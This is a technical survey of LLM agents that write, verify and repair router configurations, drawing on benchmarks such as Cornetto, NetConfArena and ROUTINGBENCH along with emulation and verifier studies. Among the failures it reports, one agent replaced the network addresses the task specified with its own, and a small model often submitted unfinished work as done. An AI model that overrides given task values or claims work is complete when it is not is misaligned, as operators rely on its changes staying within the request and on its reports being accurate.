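Scores fell as the networks grew, whether Protogeros and colleagues measured size by routers, lines of configuration or number of properties. To test whether irrelevant text was distracting the models, the researchers gave them only the files that contained faults, which an operator could not know in advance. The models almost always did worse. They apparently needed the healthy files too, perhaps because many faults are visible only as a mismatch between two routers. For instance, if one router's file lists a different autonomous system number for its neighbour from the one in the neighbour's file, the first file looks normal on its own.

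In another test, models first chose which files to read. GPT-5 mini selected 82.6% of the faulty files, and its fix score rose by 5.7 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash selected only 68.1%, so it could not repair the faults in the rest, and its score fell by 4.7 points.

Three language models compared each written diagnosis with the true list of faults and scored how many of the real faults it included and how many of its claims were correct. As the number of faults increased, the diagnoses included a much smaller share of them, but their claims became slightly more accurate. A real fault is easier to find when there are many, but the models often stopped after finding some of them. These scores are less reliable than the fix scores because they depend on the judges' opinions, and two of the three judges, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus, were also being tested.

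In some cases the models correctly identified the problem but wrote an edit that failed to solve it. GPT-4 had similar trouble with redistribution in 2023, except that it could make the edit once someone had explained the cause.

All these models are older than the leading ones of December 2026, which may well do better, but published scores do not yet show by how much. The project's public code page, nsg-ethz's *Cornetto Benchmark*, includes instructions for running newer models but no results for them. *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests models with tools on the same benchmark, but it also reports results for single answers from GPT-5 mini and three models that were not in the original test: GLM-4.7 and two small open models. None of the three is a successor to GPT-5.2, and the highest regression rate among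 the three was 34.2%.

Newer models are unlikely to have memorised the benchmark's answers, because the public dataset includes the correct configurations for only one of the 231 networks.

### Following routes through 50,000 routers

Cornetto's largest network has 754 routers, while a single data centre of a large cloud company can have more than 10,000. To repair a network of that size, a model has to predict how a change on one router will affect paths elsewhere. Ding, Niu and colleagues tested this ability separately in *ROUTINGBENCH* in September 2026. Given a change and a flow of traffic between two points, the model has to list the routers on the path before and after the change. An answer counts only if both paths are entirely correct.

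Part of their motivation is that Batfish becomes slow at this scale. It took more than an hour to analyse one flow in a data-centre network with 3,000 routers, and it failed on one with 8,000 because it ran out of memory on a server with a terabyte of memory. Brown and colleagues reported only five minutes for 2,735 devices, so the design of the network evidently matters as well as its size.

Ding and colleagues compared three ways of giving a model a network's configurations. With every configuration in the prompt, GPT-5.4 ran out of space at about 500 routers. When it received the network's layout and could request whole files, it reached about 3,100. The third method gave it 14 "skills", which are instructions and small search tools for jobs such as finding the local preference that a router assigns to one prefix. The skills let it read only the few lines it needed. With them, it handled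 networks of up to 50,000 routers within an hour and averaged 99.5% accuracy on single changes.

That figure comes from very regular networks, with routers arranged in identical groups, and the prompt explains how a path through one group determines the rest of the route. On a real network with two data centres of more than 10,000 routers each, GPT-5.4 gave the right answer for 92% of flows within a data centre and 73% of flows between the two. Longer paths caused some of the errors, because the model skipped analysing individual routers and assumed a default next step.

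A model's answer about one flow also covers much less than a verifier's check of all packets. A routing change can affect many flows, and a model with 92% accuracy on each flow would get ten flows all right only 43% of the time if its errors were independent.

Several changes at once were harder, just as several faults were in Cornetto. In the generated networks with 50,000 routers, accuracy fell to 79% when two to four changes affected the same flow. GPT-5.4 was right every time when one of two changes shut down a link, since that left only one routing rule to consider. When different protocols on different routers competed to decide the path, it was right 71% to 73% of the time and often accounted for only one of the two changes.

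## What changes when an agent can call the verifier

The benchmark by Protogeros and colleagues gives a model one attempt at a repair and doesn't show it the result. An engineer would read a few files, try a change, check the result and undo it if it made things worse. In June 2026, Asadli and colleagues gave four models the tools to work this way on the same 231 broken networks. Researchers call a language model an agent when it repeatedly picks an action and receives the result before picking the next. In the loops of Mondal and colleagues, a verifier checked every draft, but these agents choose when to run the verifier and can submit a repair without running it.

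### Eight tools and thirty steps

The agent starts with a budget of 30 steps and a message that the network has a fault. At each step it writes a short reason and calls one of eight tools.

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `list_routers` | Lists the configuration files |
| `inspect_config` | Returns one router's full configuration |
| `get_topology` | Returns the routers and links |
| `get_violated_specs` | Lists the failing properties |
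| `apply_patch` | Replaces a passage in one configuration |
| `verify` | Runs Batfish and lists the properties that the edits have restored, left broken or newly broken |
| `rollback` | Undoes every patch since the last successful verification |
| `submit` | Hands in the current files as the repair |

A patch works only if the passage to replace appears exactly once in the file. The agent's instructions include an example that changes the mask on a router's address from 255.255.255.0 to 255.255.255.252, which shrinks the link's prefix from 256 addresses to 4. All edits go to a working copy, which counts as the answer if the agent has not submitted anything after 30 steps.

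The agent keeps all its own reasoning, but a program deletes tool outputs more than five steps old, so the agent may have to spend another step rereading a file it needs again. Most steps are spent reading files. A typical run begins with the failing properties and the topology, then moves on to patches and checks in the middle steps. The agents called the verifier only two or three times per task on average, although most used up their whole budget.

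### The headline gains came without the verifier

Asadli and colleagues report that agents beat single prompts by 12% in repair and 17% in safety, averaged over the four models. In this experiment, they switched off the agents' verifier feedback to make the comparison fair, and used Batfish only to score the final submissions. The gains must therefore have come from the other changes, such as fetching files on demand and editing in several steps. In their abstract, however, they credit the gains partly to the agents' ability to validate repairs as they go.

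The two averages are evidently in percentage points, since one open model's fix score rose as much as sevenfold. GPT-5 mini's fix score rose from 33.9% to 45.2%, and its regression rate fell from 13.3% to 4.4%. The open models' regression rates were as high as 34.2% with a single prompt and below 6% with agents.

Some of this may come from more computation. GPT-5 mini cost $0.018 per network with a single prompt and $0.091 as an agent, and GLM-4.7's cost rose about fourfold.

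The agents produced better repairs than single prompts did, but their written diagnoses were worse. They identified about the same share of the real faults, but more of their claims were false. An operator who reads the diagnosis before approving a repair would have more false leads to rule out.

### What feedback adds

Asadli and colleagues then tested the verifier separately, on GPT-5 mini and on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They also tried putting the topology, the configurations and the failing properties in the prompt, so that the agent didn't have to fetch them.

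| Model | Network files | Verifier feedback | Fix score | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Fetched by the agent | No | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | Fetched by the agent | Yes | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | Already in the prompt | Yes | 49.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Fetched by the agent | No | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Fetched by the agent | Yes | 20.0% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Already in the prompt | Yes | 14.8% | 8.3% |

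With feedback, Qwen3.5-9B repaired slightly more and broke less. GPT-5 mini also broke less, but it repaired less, and the share of properties it left broken rose from 50.4% to 57.9%. Asadli and colleagues suggest that the extra checks made the model edit more cautiously. The rollback tool may also contribute, because it undoes every patch since the last successful check, including any good ones.

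Another possible cause is the step budget, since every check uses a step that the agent could have spent on reading or editing. With the files already in the prompt, GPT-5 mini reached its best fix score, 49.1%, and its regression rate stayed at 1.3%. Asadli and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to handle long inputs, which left more steps for checks and edits. Feedback may therefore lead to fewer repairs only when steps are scarce. To confirm this, they would have to run the same prompt without feedback.

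Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, did better when it fetched a few files at a time than when its context was prefilled. GPT-5 mini had also gained from choosing its files first in the original benchmark, but choosing them there didn't use up steps it needed for anything else.

The step budget made a large difference up to a point. These are GPT-5 mini's results with feedback and with files fetched on demand, next to the single prompt:

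| Setup | Fix score | Regression rate | Cost per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 33.9% | 13.3% | $0.018 |
| Agent, 10 steps | 28.5% | 2.0% | $0.023 |
| Agent, 20 steps | 42.7% | 0.9% | $0.050 |
| Agent, 30 steps | 40.8% | 1.3% | $0.049 |

An agent with ten steps repairs less than a single prompt, but it breaks far less and costs only half a cent more. GPT-5 mini stopped improving after 20 steps. For Qwen3.5-9B, longer step budgets raised the regression rate, probably because a small model handles a long history poorly.

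Asadli and colleagues think the slight decline between 20 and 30 steps might be due to chance. If chance can move the fix score by 1.9 points, it could also explain Qwen3.5-9B's gain of 1.4 points from feedback, and GPT-5 mini's loss of 4.4 points is not far outside that range. The effect on regressions is better supported. Feedback cut the regression rate by about half for one model and by 70% for the other.

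### The agent can check its own score

The `verify` tool uses the same specification that determines the agent's final score, so the agent can find every property it has broken.

An operator with a broken network would rarely have such a list. A specification mined from last week's configurations might come close, if the fault is newer than that and the policy hasn't changed since. Otherwise the operator has whatever requirements someone wrote down. If those requirements cover the customers' traffic but not a backup server, a patch that reconnects a customer and cuts off the server would pass with no regressions reported. The 1.3% therefore applies to a verifier that checks everything the network should do. Asadli and colleagues compare the specification to a set of unit tests. A stricter experiment would hide some of those tests from the agent and use them only for scoring.

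Even with this information, the agent still broke some properties. Nothing in the setup forces it to act on the verifier's report. The instructions only recommend a rollback after a regression, and when the steps run out, the working copy is submitted as it is. A separate program could accept a repair only if Batfish found no regressions, and otherwise keep the original files. The regression rate on this benchmark would then be zero by construction, but the fix score would be lower because the program would also reject repairs that fixed a hundred properties and broke one.

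Asadli and colleagues similarly suggest that real deployments screen edits against known invariants before applying them, and ask a person to approve high-risk changes.

### How many attempts should a loop need?

Every loop needs a limit on attempts, and the 30-step limit in this study was chosen rather than calculated. In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) try to calculate how long such a loop should take. They study software verification, but their argument doesn't depend on what the model writes.

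They divide the work into four stages. The model has to generate code, get it to compile, find loop invariants (statements that stay true on every pass through a loop), and get a constraint solver to prove the program correct. At each stage, an attempt succeeds with probability δ and the process moves to the next stage. If the attempt fails, the process stays where it is and the model tries again:

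P(i → i + 1) = δ

P(i → i) = 1 − δ

This is a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each move depends only on the current state. The state "verified" comes after the fourth stage, and the process cannot leave it. If δ is above zero, the chain reaches this state with probability 1.

If each attempt succeeds with probability δ, a stage takes 1/δ attempts on average. The average for all four is

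E[n] = 1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ = 4/δ

For δ = 0.25, 4/δ gives 16 steps. Dantas and colleagues call this an upper bound on the expected number of steps, but their theorem makes it the exact average. Elsewhere in the paper they give a different exact value, 4/δ − 3, or 13 steps. That formula is correct if one counts drafts, because the model fails 12 times on average and each failure requires a new draft in addition to the first one. Counting drafts suits the router loops better, because a configuration that parses goes directly to the behaviour check without being rewritten.

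Neither number is a safe place to stop. In the model with δ = 0.25, about 40% of runs need more than 16 steps, and about 4% need more than 30. Dantas and colleagues also give a formula for this tail, which is meant to help engineers set timeouts:

P(n > k) ≤ α(1 − δ)ᵏ

Here α is a constant that depends on δ. For δ = 0.25 and k = 16, the right-hand side is at most 0.16, well below the true value of 0.40, so the formula is wrong. The chance of a long run eventually shrinks exponentially, but it shrinks more slowly at first because a run can get stuck in any of four stages.

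If the stages of a loop have different chances of success, δᵢ, the average number of steps is the sum of 1/δᵢ over the stages. For example, if a draft passes a syntax check 80% of the time and a behaviour check 20% of the time, a translation would take an average of 1.25 + 5 = 6.25 steps. Even perfect syntax would save only 0.25 steps, because the behaviour check accounts for 5 of them.

Dantas and colleagues report that 90,000 trials confirmed their theory, with an average within 1% of 4/δ for every value of δ they tried. In these trials, a program drew random numbers from the distributions that the theory assumes and added them up, which took about a tenth of a second in total. The trials used no language model or verifier, so the agreement shows only that the averages are right if the assumptions are. Dantas and colleagues leave tests with real models to future work.

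### Errors that models repeat or bring back

The most doubtful assumption is that δ stays the same from one attempt to the next. Dantas and colleagues collect published success rates from 36% to 88% to show that their values are realistic, including GPT-4's rate of 54.3% for repairing security flaws at the first attempt. But a rate like this is an average over many tasks, and the theorem requires the chance of success on another attempt at the same task.

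Models with the same first-attempt success rate can get very different results from retries. Suppose a model solves half of a set of one-stage tasks at the first attempt. If it has a 50% chance on every task at each attempt, it will have solved about 97% of them after five attempts. If half the tasks are easy for it and the other half are beyond it, it will still have solved only 50%, however many attempts it makes.

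GPT-4's redistribution error in the 2023 translation looks more like the second case. For that error, δ was close to zero until a person supplied the missing condition and close to one afterward, so an average of the two values would not describe δ at either stage.

GPT-4 also brought back errors it had already fixed, and the chain of Dantas and colleagues has no move backwards. Adding one shows how much it matters. Let ρ be the chance that an attempt sends the draft back one stage, for instance because a policy repair has introduced a syntax error. If hᵢ is the average number of attempts needed to get from stage i to the next one, then

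h₁ = 1/δ

hᵢ = (1 + ρ·hᵢ₋₁)/δ

With δ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.25, the four stages take 4, 8, 12 and 16 attempts. The total is 40 instead of 16, although the chance of progress at each stage has not changed.

The results of Asadli and colleagues also fit poorly with a fixed chance of progress, under which more steps would keep producing more repairs. GPT-5 mini gained 14.2 points between 10 and 20 steps but nothing in the next 10, although its score was still below half of the maximum. This is only indirect evidence, because the agent uses most of its steps to read files rather than to try new repairs.

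Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that δ can drift, for example as a long conversation fills the model's input. They propose monitoring the success rate over recent attempts and, if it falls below 0.3, clearing the conversation or making the model's output more random. This could help a model that keeps repeating itself, but it would not supply a fact missing from the prompt, such as the protocol a route came from. It also would not help with a specification that contradicts itself, because δ is then zero whatever the model does. For router configurations, a more useful signal is probably the same counterexample coming back after two or three attempts, at which point a person should look at the prompt and the specification.

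### A small model that runs on the operator's own hardware

Operators who don't want to send their configurations to an outside company need a model they can run themselves. *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Lira, Caicedo and Da Fonseca, 2025) describes SLM_netconfig, a system built for this purpose around Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 5,097 pairs of questions and Cisco configurations, using a free GPU on Google Colab.

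The pairs came from Cisco's manuals. A second small language model, Llama-3-8B, extracted requirements and the matching commands, and a later step rephrased the requirements as questions. One of the examples in the paper shows a risk of this method. The question is how to enable OSPF on all interfaces, and the answer includes this command:

```
network 192.168.1.0 0.0.0.255 area 0
```

The command is valid, but it covers only interfaces with addresses in 192.168.1.0/24. A model trained on such pairs can learn to answer a general request with the numbers from a manual's example.

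In SLM_netconfig, an agent passes the request to the model and the resulting configuration to a verifier. According to Lira and colleagues, the verifier checks that the configuration has valid syntax, meets the device's standards and matches the intended goal. It also looks for logical inconsistencies, missing dependencies and conflicting commands. If it finds a problem, it returns a report with suggestions, which the agent turns into a new prompt. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves the configuration or the system reaches its limit on attempts. Lira and colleagues do not name the program that runs these checks or explain how it represents the goal of a plain-English request. It is therefore hard to tell whether approval is a proof, as with Lightyear, or something closer to INTA's comparison by a language model.

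They tested the trained model on 99 requests and compared it with their earlier system, LLM-NetCFG, which uses a language model with no special training.

| Measure | LLM-NetCFG | SLM_netconfig |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax fully correct | 42% | 57% |
| Syntax partly correct | 12% | 38% |
| Goal fully met | 64% | 74% |

Training reduced the share of configurations with plainly invalid syntax from 46% to 5%. But the "partly correct" category includes commands with a wrong keyword or the wrong order, which a router would reject. Since 74% of the configurations met their goal and only 57% had fully correct syntax, at least 17% counted as meeting it despite flawed syntax. The goal score evidently measures whether the model chose the right kind of commands, not whether a router would do what the operator asked.

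The syntax score also suggests that these figures describe the model's output before verification, since a working syntax check, such as INTA's, should have sent the other 43% back for correction. Lira and colleagues do not compare results with and without their verifier, so its contribution is unknown.

SLM_netconfig was faster than the earlier system and handled most requests in one to three minutes. One took 26 minutes.

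### Validation in production at Meta

A large company has more to lose from a bad configuration, but it also has validation tools that predate language models. *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Confucius, a framework that Meta uses to build language-model applications for managing its own network. When the paper was presented, Confucius had been in operation for two years and supported more than 60 applications.

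Confucius represents a network-management task as a directed acyclic graph, a set of steps with arrows showing which must come before which, and no loops. Several language-model agents work on the steps and can use Meta's existing management tools and stored documents. The framework also has standard ways for people to intervene. Application designers can use such a graph to require validation before deployment, whereas the agent of Asadli and colleagues could skip it.

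For critical operations, Confucius relies on Meta's existing network validation methods. Wang, Lin and colleagues also added their own validation framework to prevent regressions. The two years and the 60 applications are good evidence that engineers at a very large network find the arrangement usable, but they don't show its error rate. Measuring that would require knowing how many of the models' proposals the validation rejected and how many faulty ones it let through.

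## Checking configurations by running them on emulated routers

Batfish and Lightyear use a model to predict what routers will do with a configuration. An engineer can also run the configuration through emulation, which uses virtual devices running real router software. The engineer loads each draft into a device, connects the devices as in the planned network, waits for the routes to settle, and tests the result. Politis used emulation to test the three chatbots' configurations for six Cisco routers.

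### Starting a virtual copy of a network

The major router vendors now offer their software as images that run on an ordinary server. *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* (Krentsel, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that uses these images. An open-source emulator starts one container (a lightweight isolated environment) per router and connects the containers through virtual links. The user can also supply the announcements that outside neighbours would send. The routers then exchange routes as they would in production, and the network has settled once the forwarding tables stop changing.

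Krentsel and colleagues ran up to 60 emulated Arista routers on one server and 1,000 devices on a cluster of 17 machines. Each emulated router needed half a processor core and 1 GB of memory. They also copied a 30-router part of their production network, with millions of routes from each outside neighbour. The emulator took 12 to 17 minutes to start, and the routes took about three minutes to settle. A feedback loop needs to start the emulator only once, because it can load each new draft configuration into routers that are already running.

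Batfish still needs far less memory and computation than emulation, and can analyse thousands of devices on a laptop. In *REAL*, Xia, Li and colleagues consider ordinary emulation impractical for large networks because it needs so much of both.

### What emulation covers and what it misses

An emulated router behaves as its vendor programmed it, including in ways that no manual describes. Emulation could therefore settle whether Cisco routers combine the four community conditions in GPT-4's filter with AND, as Batfish does, or with OR. Loading the filter into the operator's version of the Cisco software and announcing a route with the label 101:1 would show which one that version uses.

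Emulation can also expose faults in the router software itself. Krentsel and colleagues describe an outage in which one vendor's router sent an unusual but valid BGP announcement, and another vendor's routing program crashed while reading it. A verifier that models BGP the same way for every vendor would not predict the crash.

To get these benefits, the engineer has to emulate the software that the real routers run. *FaulT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for troubleshooting agents, uses five Cisco networks translated for FRRouting. Containers make such experiments easy to repeat, but Cisco's commands and ACLs don't correspond one-to-one with FRRouting's, and a translated network no longer tests Cisco's software. Even the vendor's own image runs without the router's physical forwarding chips. Krentsel and colleagues found a hardware fault that kept the expected forwarding entries out of a router's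 memory, which emulation would not have revealed.

The main limitation is that each run produces one settled network. To check every failure of a single link in a network with 40 links, an engineer needs 40 further runs. Every pair of failures takes 780:

40 × 39 / 2 = 780

If each run took three minutes to settle, running the pairs one after another would take 39 hours. Timing adds more cases, because BGP can break a tie by choosing the route whose announcement arrived first, so the same configurations can settle differently in another run.

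Tests usually cover only part of the settled network as well. A `ping` tests only whether one router can reach one address. Krentsel and colleagues avoid this limit by exporting the emulated routers' forwarding tables to Batfish, which checks all packets as it would with tables it had computed itself.

| Method | Source of router behaviour | What it checks | Failures and outside announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
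| Batfish's forwarding queries | Model | All packets | One set at a time |
| Lightyear | Model | All routes | All |
| Emulation with test commands | Router software | Whatever the tests examine | One set at a time |
| Emulation with tables exported to Batfish | Router software | All packets | One set at a time |

In *Network test automation* (2021), Batfish's developers recommend Batfish for everyday configuration changes and emulation for new software versions and unfamiliar features. They have an interest in the comparison, and one of their objections to emulation, that vendors provide no image for some devices, has since weakened. But dividing the work this way still makes sense where Batfish supports the operator's routers. Krentsel and colleagues would replace hand-written models of routing altogether, whereas Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever use emulators to correct them in *Self-evolving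 network verifiers* (2026).

### How NetConfArena tests agents

NetConfArena, a benchmark that researchers at Tsinghua University published in August 2026, gives language-model agents configuration tasks in emulated networks. Its developers started from vendor manuals, tutorials and practice exercises. A language model turned each exercise into a request, a network layout, starting configurations and a set of tests, which people reviewed. A script then ran a reference solution in the emulator to confirm that it passed the tests. This step matters because a language model that writes a test can make the same mistake as the agent that takes it.

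The result was 96 task templates. The developers filled in each one five times with different router names, addresses and other values, to make memorised answers less useful. They tested four models, each with "thinking" (written reasoning before an action) switched on and off:

96 × 5 = 480 tasks

480 × 4 × 2 = 3,840 runs

An agent has 20 turns and can take one of five actions in each.

| Action | What it does |
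|---|---|
| `get_running_config` | Reads the current configurations of chosen routers |
| `apply_config` | Enters commands and returns any error messages |
| `execute_validation` | Runs a read-only command such as `show ip route` or `ping` |
| `wait` | Gives the routes time to settle |
| `submit` | Ends the task |

Agents in NetConfArena, unlike those of Asadli and colleagues, never see the tests used to score them, so they have to work out from the request what to check.

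### One task from request to accepted result

In one of the tasks, four routers form a ring: Core, Aria, Eason, Brick and back to Core. Three prefixes belong to Core, and each has its own requirement:

- Traffic for 1.1.1.0/24 must enter Core over the link from Brick.
- Brick must reach 11.11.11.0/24 through Eason, not over its direct link to Core.
- Aria and Brick must be able to reach 111.111.111.0/24, but Eason must not.

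The routers use RIP, an old protocol that prefers the route with the fewest hops and treats 16 hops as unreachable. An operator can make a route less preferred with an offset list, which adds to the hop count for chosen prefixes on one interface.

The agent read the four configurations, updated the RIP settings and announced Core's prefixes. It then tried to add five hops to 1.1.1.0/24 on the link from Core to Aria. The router rejected the command because the agent had entered it in the wrong configuration mode. On the next turn the agent put it in the right place:

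```
router rip
 offset-list P1 out 5 Ethernet0/0
```

P1 is an ACL that contains 1.1.1.0/24. Aria's direct route now counted as 1 + 5 = 6 hops and its route through Eason and Brick as 3, so it should have sent traffic the longer way round the ring. The agent made a similar change on Brick for the second prefix. For the third, it added 16 hops to Core's announcements to Aria, using a list called P3 on the same interface. The router accepted this command without reporting an error.

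After waiting 30 seconds, the agent looked at the routing tables. Aria was using its direct link for 1.1.1.0/24 again. It had also lost its route to 111.111.111.0/24, while Eason, which was supposed to lose its route there, still had one through Brick. The agent reread Core's configuration and found that list P3 had replaced list P1. The router keeps only one such list per interface and direction.

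The agent restored P1 and moved the third policy to Eason. Its first command there used a form the router does not support, so the agent switched to the form that had worked on Core and blocked the prefix on both of Eason's links. The routing tables then met all three requirements. As a last check, the agent sent five pings to 111.111.111.111 from each of the other routers. All five succeeded from Aria and Brick, and none did from Eason. The agent submitted on turn 19 and passed every hidden test.

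The router reported two of the agent's mistakes as invalid input. It gave no warning when P3 replaced P1, and the agent found this only by checking the routes. A verifier would also have caught it, but only if its model included the rule that each interface can have only one list.

### Pass rates and partial scores

The test score in the table is the share of tests the agent passed in each task, averaged across tasks. The pass rate is the share of tasks in which the agent passed every test.

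| Model | Thinking | Test score | Pass rate | Ran out of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 33.7% | 4.6% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 45.7% | 9.4% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 65.6% | 23.3% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 72.8% | 42.1% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Off | 91.4% | 65.6% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | On | 93.3% | 79.4% | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Off | 96.1% | 85.2% | 23.5% |
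| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | On | 86.2% | 73.8% | 13.1% |

The pass rate is the more useful number for an operator, because a network that meets most of its requirements may still be unusable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash without thinking passed 91.4% of the tests on average but failed at least one test in about a third of the tasks.

An agent could pass without submitting its solution if the network passed every test when the agent's turns ran out. DeepSeek-V4-Pro without thinking passed in 85.2% of runs. It submitted a correct solution in 73.1% of runs, and in another 12.1% it ran out of turns before submitting one. About 96% of its submissions were correct, compared with only 17% for Qwen3-8B with thinking, so Qwen3-8B's judgement that a task is finished is very unreliable.

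Excluding submissions and configuration reads, the stronger DeepSeek settings used about 52% to 59% of their actions for validation. Qwen3-8B used a much larger share of its actions to change configurations. This doesn't prove that more checking would help Qwen3-8B, which often repeated commands or entered invalid ones and might not have been able to use the results.

Thinking helped both Qwen models but lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass rate by 11.4 percentage points. Much of the drop came from how the model used the interface, which accepts only one action per turn. With thinking on, the model sometimes wrote several actions in one turn, received an error message, and then submitted the task without having configured anything. This happened in 7.9% of runs with thinking on and never with it off. If the model would otherwise have passed those tasks at its usual rate of 85.2%, these failures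 account for 6.7 of the 11.4 points. An interface that ran the first action and ignored the rest might recover most of that loss.

Scores also varied a good deal between versions of the same task. In the typical setting, more than half of the variation was between runs that differed only in names, addresses and similar values. The developers could not separate the effect of these values from randomness in the models' output. Either way, an agent that solves a task once may fail when the addresses change.

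The test used small networks and did not include models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) tested GPT-5, a 2025 model, on five tasks with emulated FRRouting devices. GPT-5 succeeded in 24% of 75 runs, with success rates of 60% on a basic RIP task, 13.3% across two OSPF tasks and 16.7% across two BGP tasks. The two benchmarks use different tasks and router software, so their results can't be used to rank GPT-5 against DeepSeek's models.

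Twabi and colleagues also enter each successful solution a second time, because automation tools often reapply configurations. One of their examples makes all interfaces passive, which stops them from forming OSPF connections, and then reactivates one. This is harmless the first time but can briefly break a working connection when repeated. But they score the network after it has settled again, so a connection that recovers in time would pass. To catch the interruption, a test would have to send traffic while the commands run.

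### Four ways an agent fails

NetConfArena's developers read through failed runs and sorted the failures into four categories. They do not report how common each one is.

Some agents lacked the necessary knowledge. In one task, an agent had to combine several RIP routes into a summary, which requires the command `ip summary-address rip` on an interface. The agent instead used a workaround from BGP and OSPF, adding static routes that discard traffic and redistributing them into RIP. The summary never appeared, and the extra changes disturbed RIP settings that the task required.

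The developers call a second pattern "unproductive hesitation". An agent that had to connect BGP neighbours kept checking the list of neighbours and the advertised routes but never finished setting up the connections. It received accurate feedback but didn't act on it. Twabi and colleagues saw the same behaviour in Qwen3-Coder-30b, which ran many diagnostic commands but rarely changed the configuration.

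Other agents gave up early. In a task about BGP peer groups, which let several neighbours share configuration, the interface could not read one agent's first turn, and the agent submitted on its second. Agents in other settings got full marks on this task.

The last category is deviation from the specification. One agent had to build a virtual private network over links with addresses that began with 192.168. It replaced those addresses with its own, which began with 10. The new configuration was consistent but failed the tests that checked for the original addresses. A syntax check would have accepted it. Mondal and colleagues' topology checker, which compares a draft's addresses with a machine-readable plan, would have reported the change before anyone started an emulator. The NetConfArena paper similarly suggests blocking any action that overwrites a value given in the task.

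### Making every draft run

Agents in NetConfArena decide whether to test a change, whereas GraphCue, a system from December 2025, runs every configuration it drafts. GraphCue writes configurations for software-defined networks, in which a central controller programs the switches.

GraphCue describes the requested network as a graph. A small neural network, trained to give similar graphs similar lists of numbers, converts the graph into one of these lists. GraphCue uses the list to find the most similar case with a validated solution, and puts that case into a structured prompt. A language model writes the configuration, and a checker runs it in containers. If a test fails, GraphCue adds the failure as a constraint on the next draft.

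On 628 test cases, GraphCue passed 88.2% within 20 rounds, and 95% of the verification loops finished within nine seconds. It did substantially worse without the similar case or the structured prompt, so feedback from failed drafts was not enough alone. About 74 cases still failed after 20 rounds. The model probably hardly ever gets these right, so a higher limit would add little.

GraphCue's pass rate also appears to come from the same checker that supplies the feedback. It measures how often the loop satisfies that checker's tests. A hidden test set, as in NetConfArena, would be needed to check whether the configurations also meet requirements that the tests don't cover.

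### A full pass with a route leak

NetConfArena warns that a configuration can pass every hidden test and still leak routes or break connections outside the task. Its tests check for unwanted behaviour only when the request explicitly forbids it. In the RIP task, the request said that Eason must not reach a prefix, so the tests could check this.

Suppose an operator asks an agent to connect a network to ISP1 and ISP2 and make the customer reachable from both. The operator doesn't mention traffic between the providers. The agent could leave out the export filters, so the network would send ISP1's routes to ISP2. Both BGP sessions would come up, the customer would answer pings from both sides, and the agent would still get full marks.

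*A Framework to Evaluate LLM Agents for Network Configuration* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related benchmark that counts any run as correct if it passes all tests. If the run's commands differ substantially from the known solutions, the benchmark adds them to its reference solutions. Without further review, a configuration that leaks routes but passes the tests could become a reference, and later agents would get a higher command score for resembling it.

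NetConfArena's developers plan to add formal verification tools to widen their tests. Batfish can already compare how two sets of forwarding tables, including tables from emulated routers, handle all packets. Krentsel and colleagues tried this on six routers by shutting down one BGP session, and the comparison found the lost connections without a test for each one. If the emulation includes a router for ISP2, a leaked route would show up as a change in that router's table, but someone would still have to recognise that the operator did not want the change.

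## What an accepted configuration can still get wrong

If an agent leaves out the filter between two internet providers, its configuration can still pass every test when none of them checks for route leaks. A verifier can miss other errors because it checks too few conditions, skips lines it cannot parse, models the router incorrectly, or checks only the network's final state.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

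Cornetto, the repair benchmark by Protogeros and colleagues, grades repairs on four kinds of property, all concerning how traffic travels from a router to a prefix. A model could delete a router's time-server settings during a repair and still get a full score. The router's clock would then drift, and engineers would struggle to match its logs with those of other routers after a fault. Batfish can check these settings, as Brown and colleagues mention, but only if a user asks it to.

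Engineers can at least measure how much of a configuration their tests cover. *Test Coverage for Network Configurations* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2022) presents NetCov, a program that lists the configuration lines covered by a set of tests. A line counts as covered if a test checks it directly or checks a route that the line helped produce. For example, if a test confirms that router R1 has a route to 10.10.1.0/24, NetCov traces the route back to router R2, which announced it, and marks the lines in both routers' configurations that helped produce it.

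Xu and colleagues tried this on Internet2, a backbone network that spans the United States. Three tests from an earlier verification project covered only 26% of its configuration lines. Adding three more tests, written using NetCov's report, raised the figure to 43%. Even high coverage doesn't show that a configuration is correct, because a test can exercise a line and still check for the wrong behaviour. NetCov also cannot detect omissions, such as a missing export filter, because there is no line to mark as untested.

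### Conditions that the check left out

Batfish's forwarding queries cover only the working links and outside announcements that the user supplies. In the example by Xu and colleagues, R1's import policy denies one prefix from R2 and sets a preference for another. If a language model writes the wrong prefix in the deny rule, the error doesn't change R1's routing table, and every forwarding query passes, until R2 announces the prefix that R1 should reject.

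In one of their scenarios, tests that examined the entire forwarding state still left more than half of the configuration lines untested. Many lines in a router's configuration take effect only when a link fails or a neighbour makes a mistake. A query about the route map itself, like the ones Mondal and colleagues used for the star network, would detect the incorrect prefix because such a query covers every route a neighbour could send.

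### Lines the verifier cannot read

In 2025, Krentsel and colleagues gave Batfish 1,500 router configurations from Google's production network. Batfish could not parse any of them because they used features it does not support. An operator would at least know that the check had failed.

A file that Batfish can only partly read is more likely to mislead. Krentsel and colleagues simplified some production configurations to between 62 and 82 lines each, and Batfish still did not recognise 38 to 42 lines per file. Some of those lines control features such as status lights and temperature, which have no effect on routing. Others switch on MPLS, a method of forwarding packets by label instead of by destination address. If Batfish ignores the MPLS lines and computes routes from the rest, its results describe a network without MPLS.

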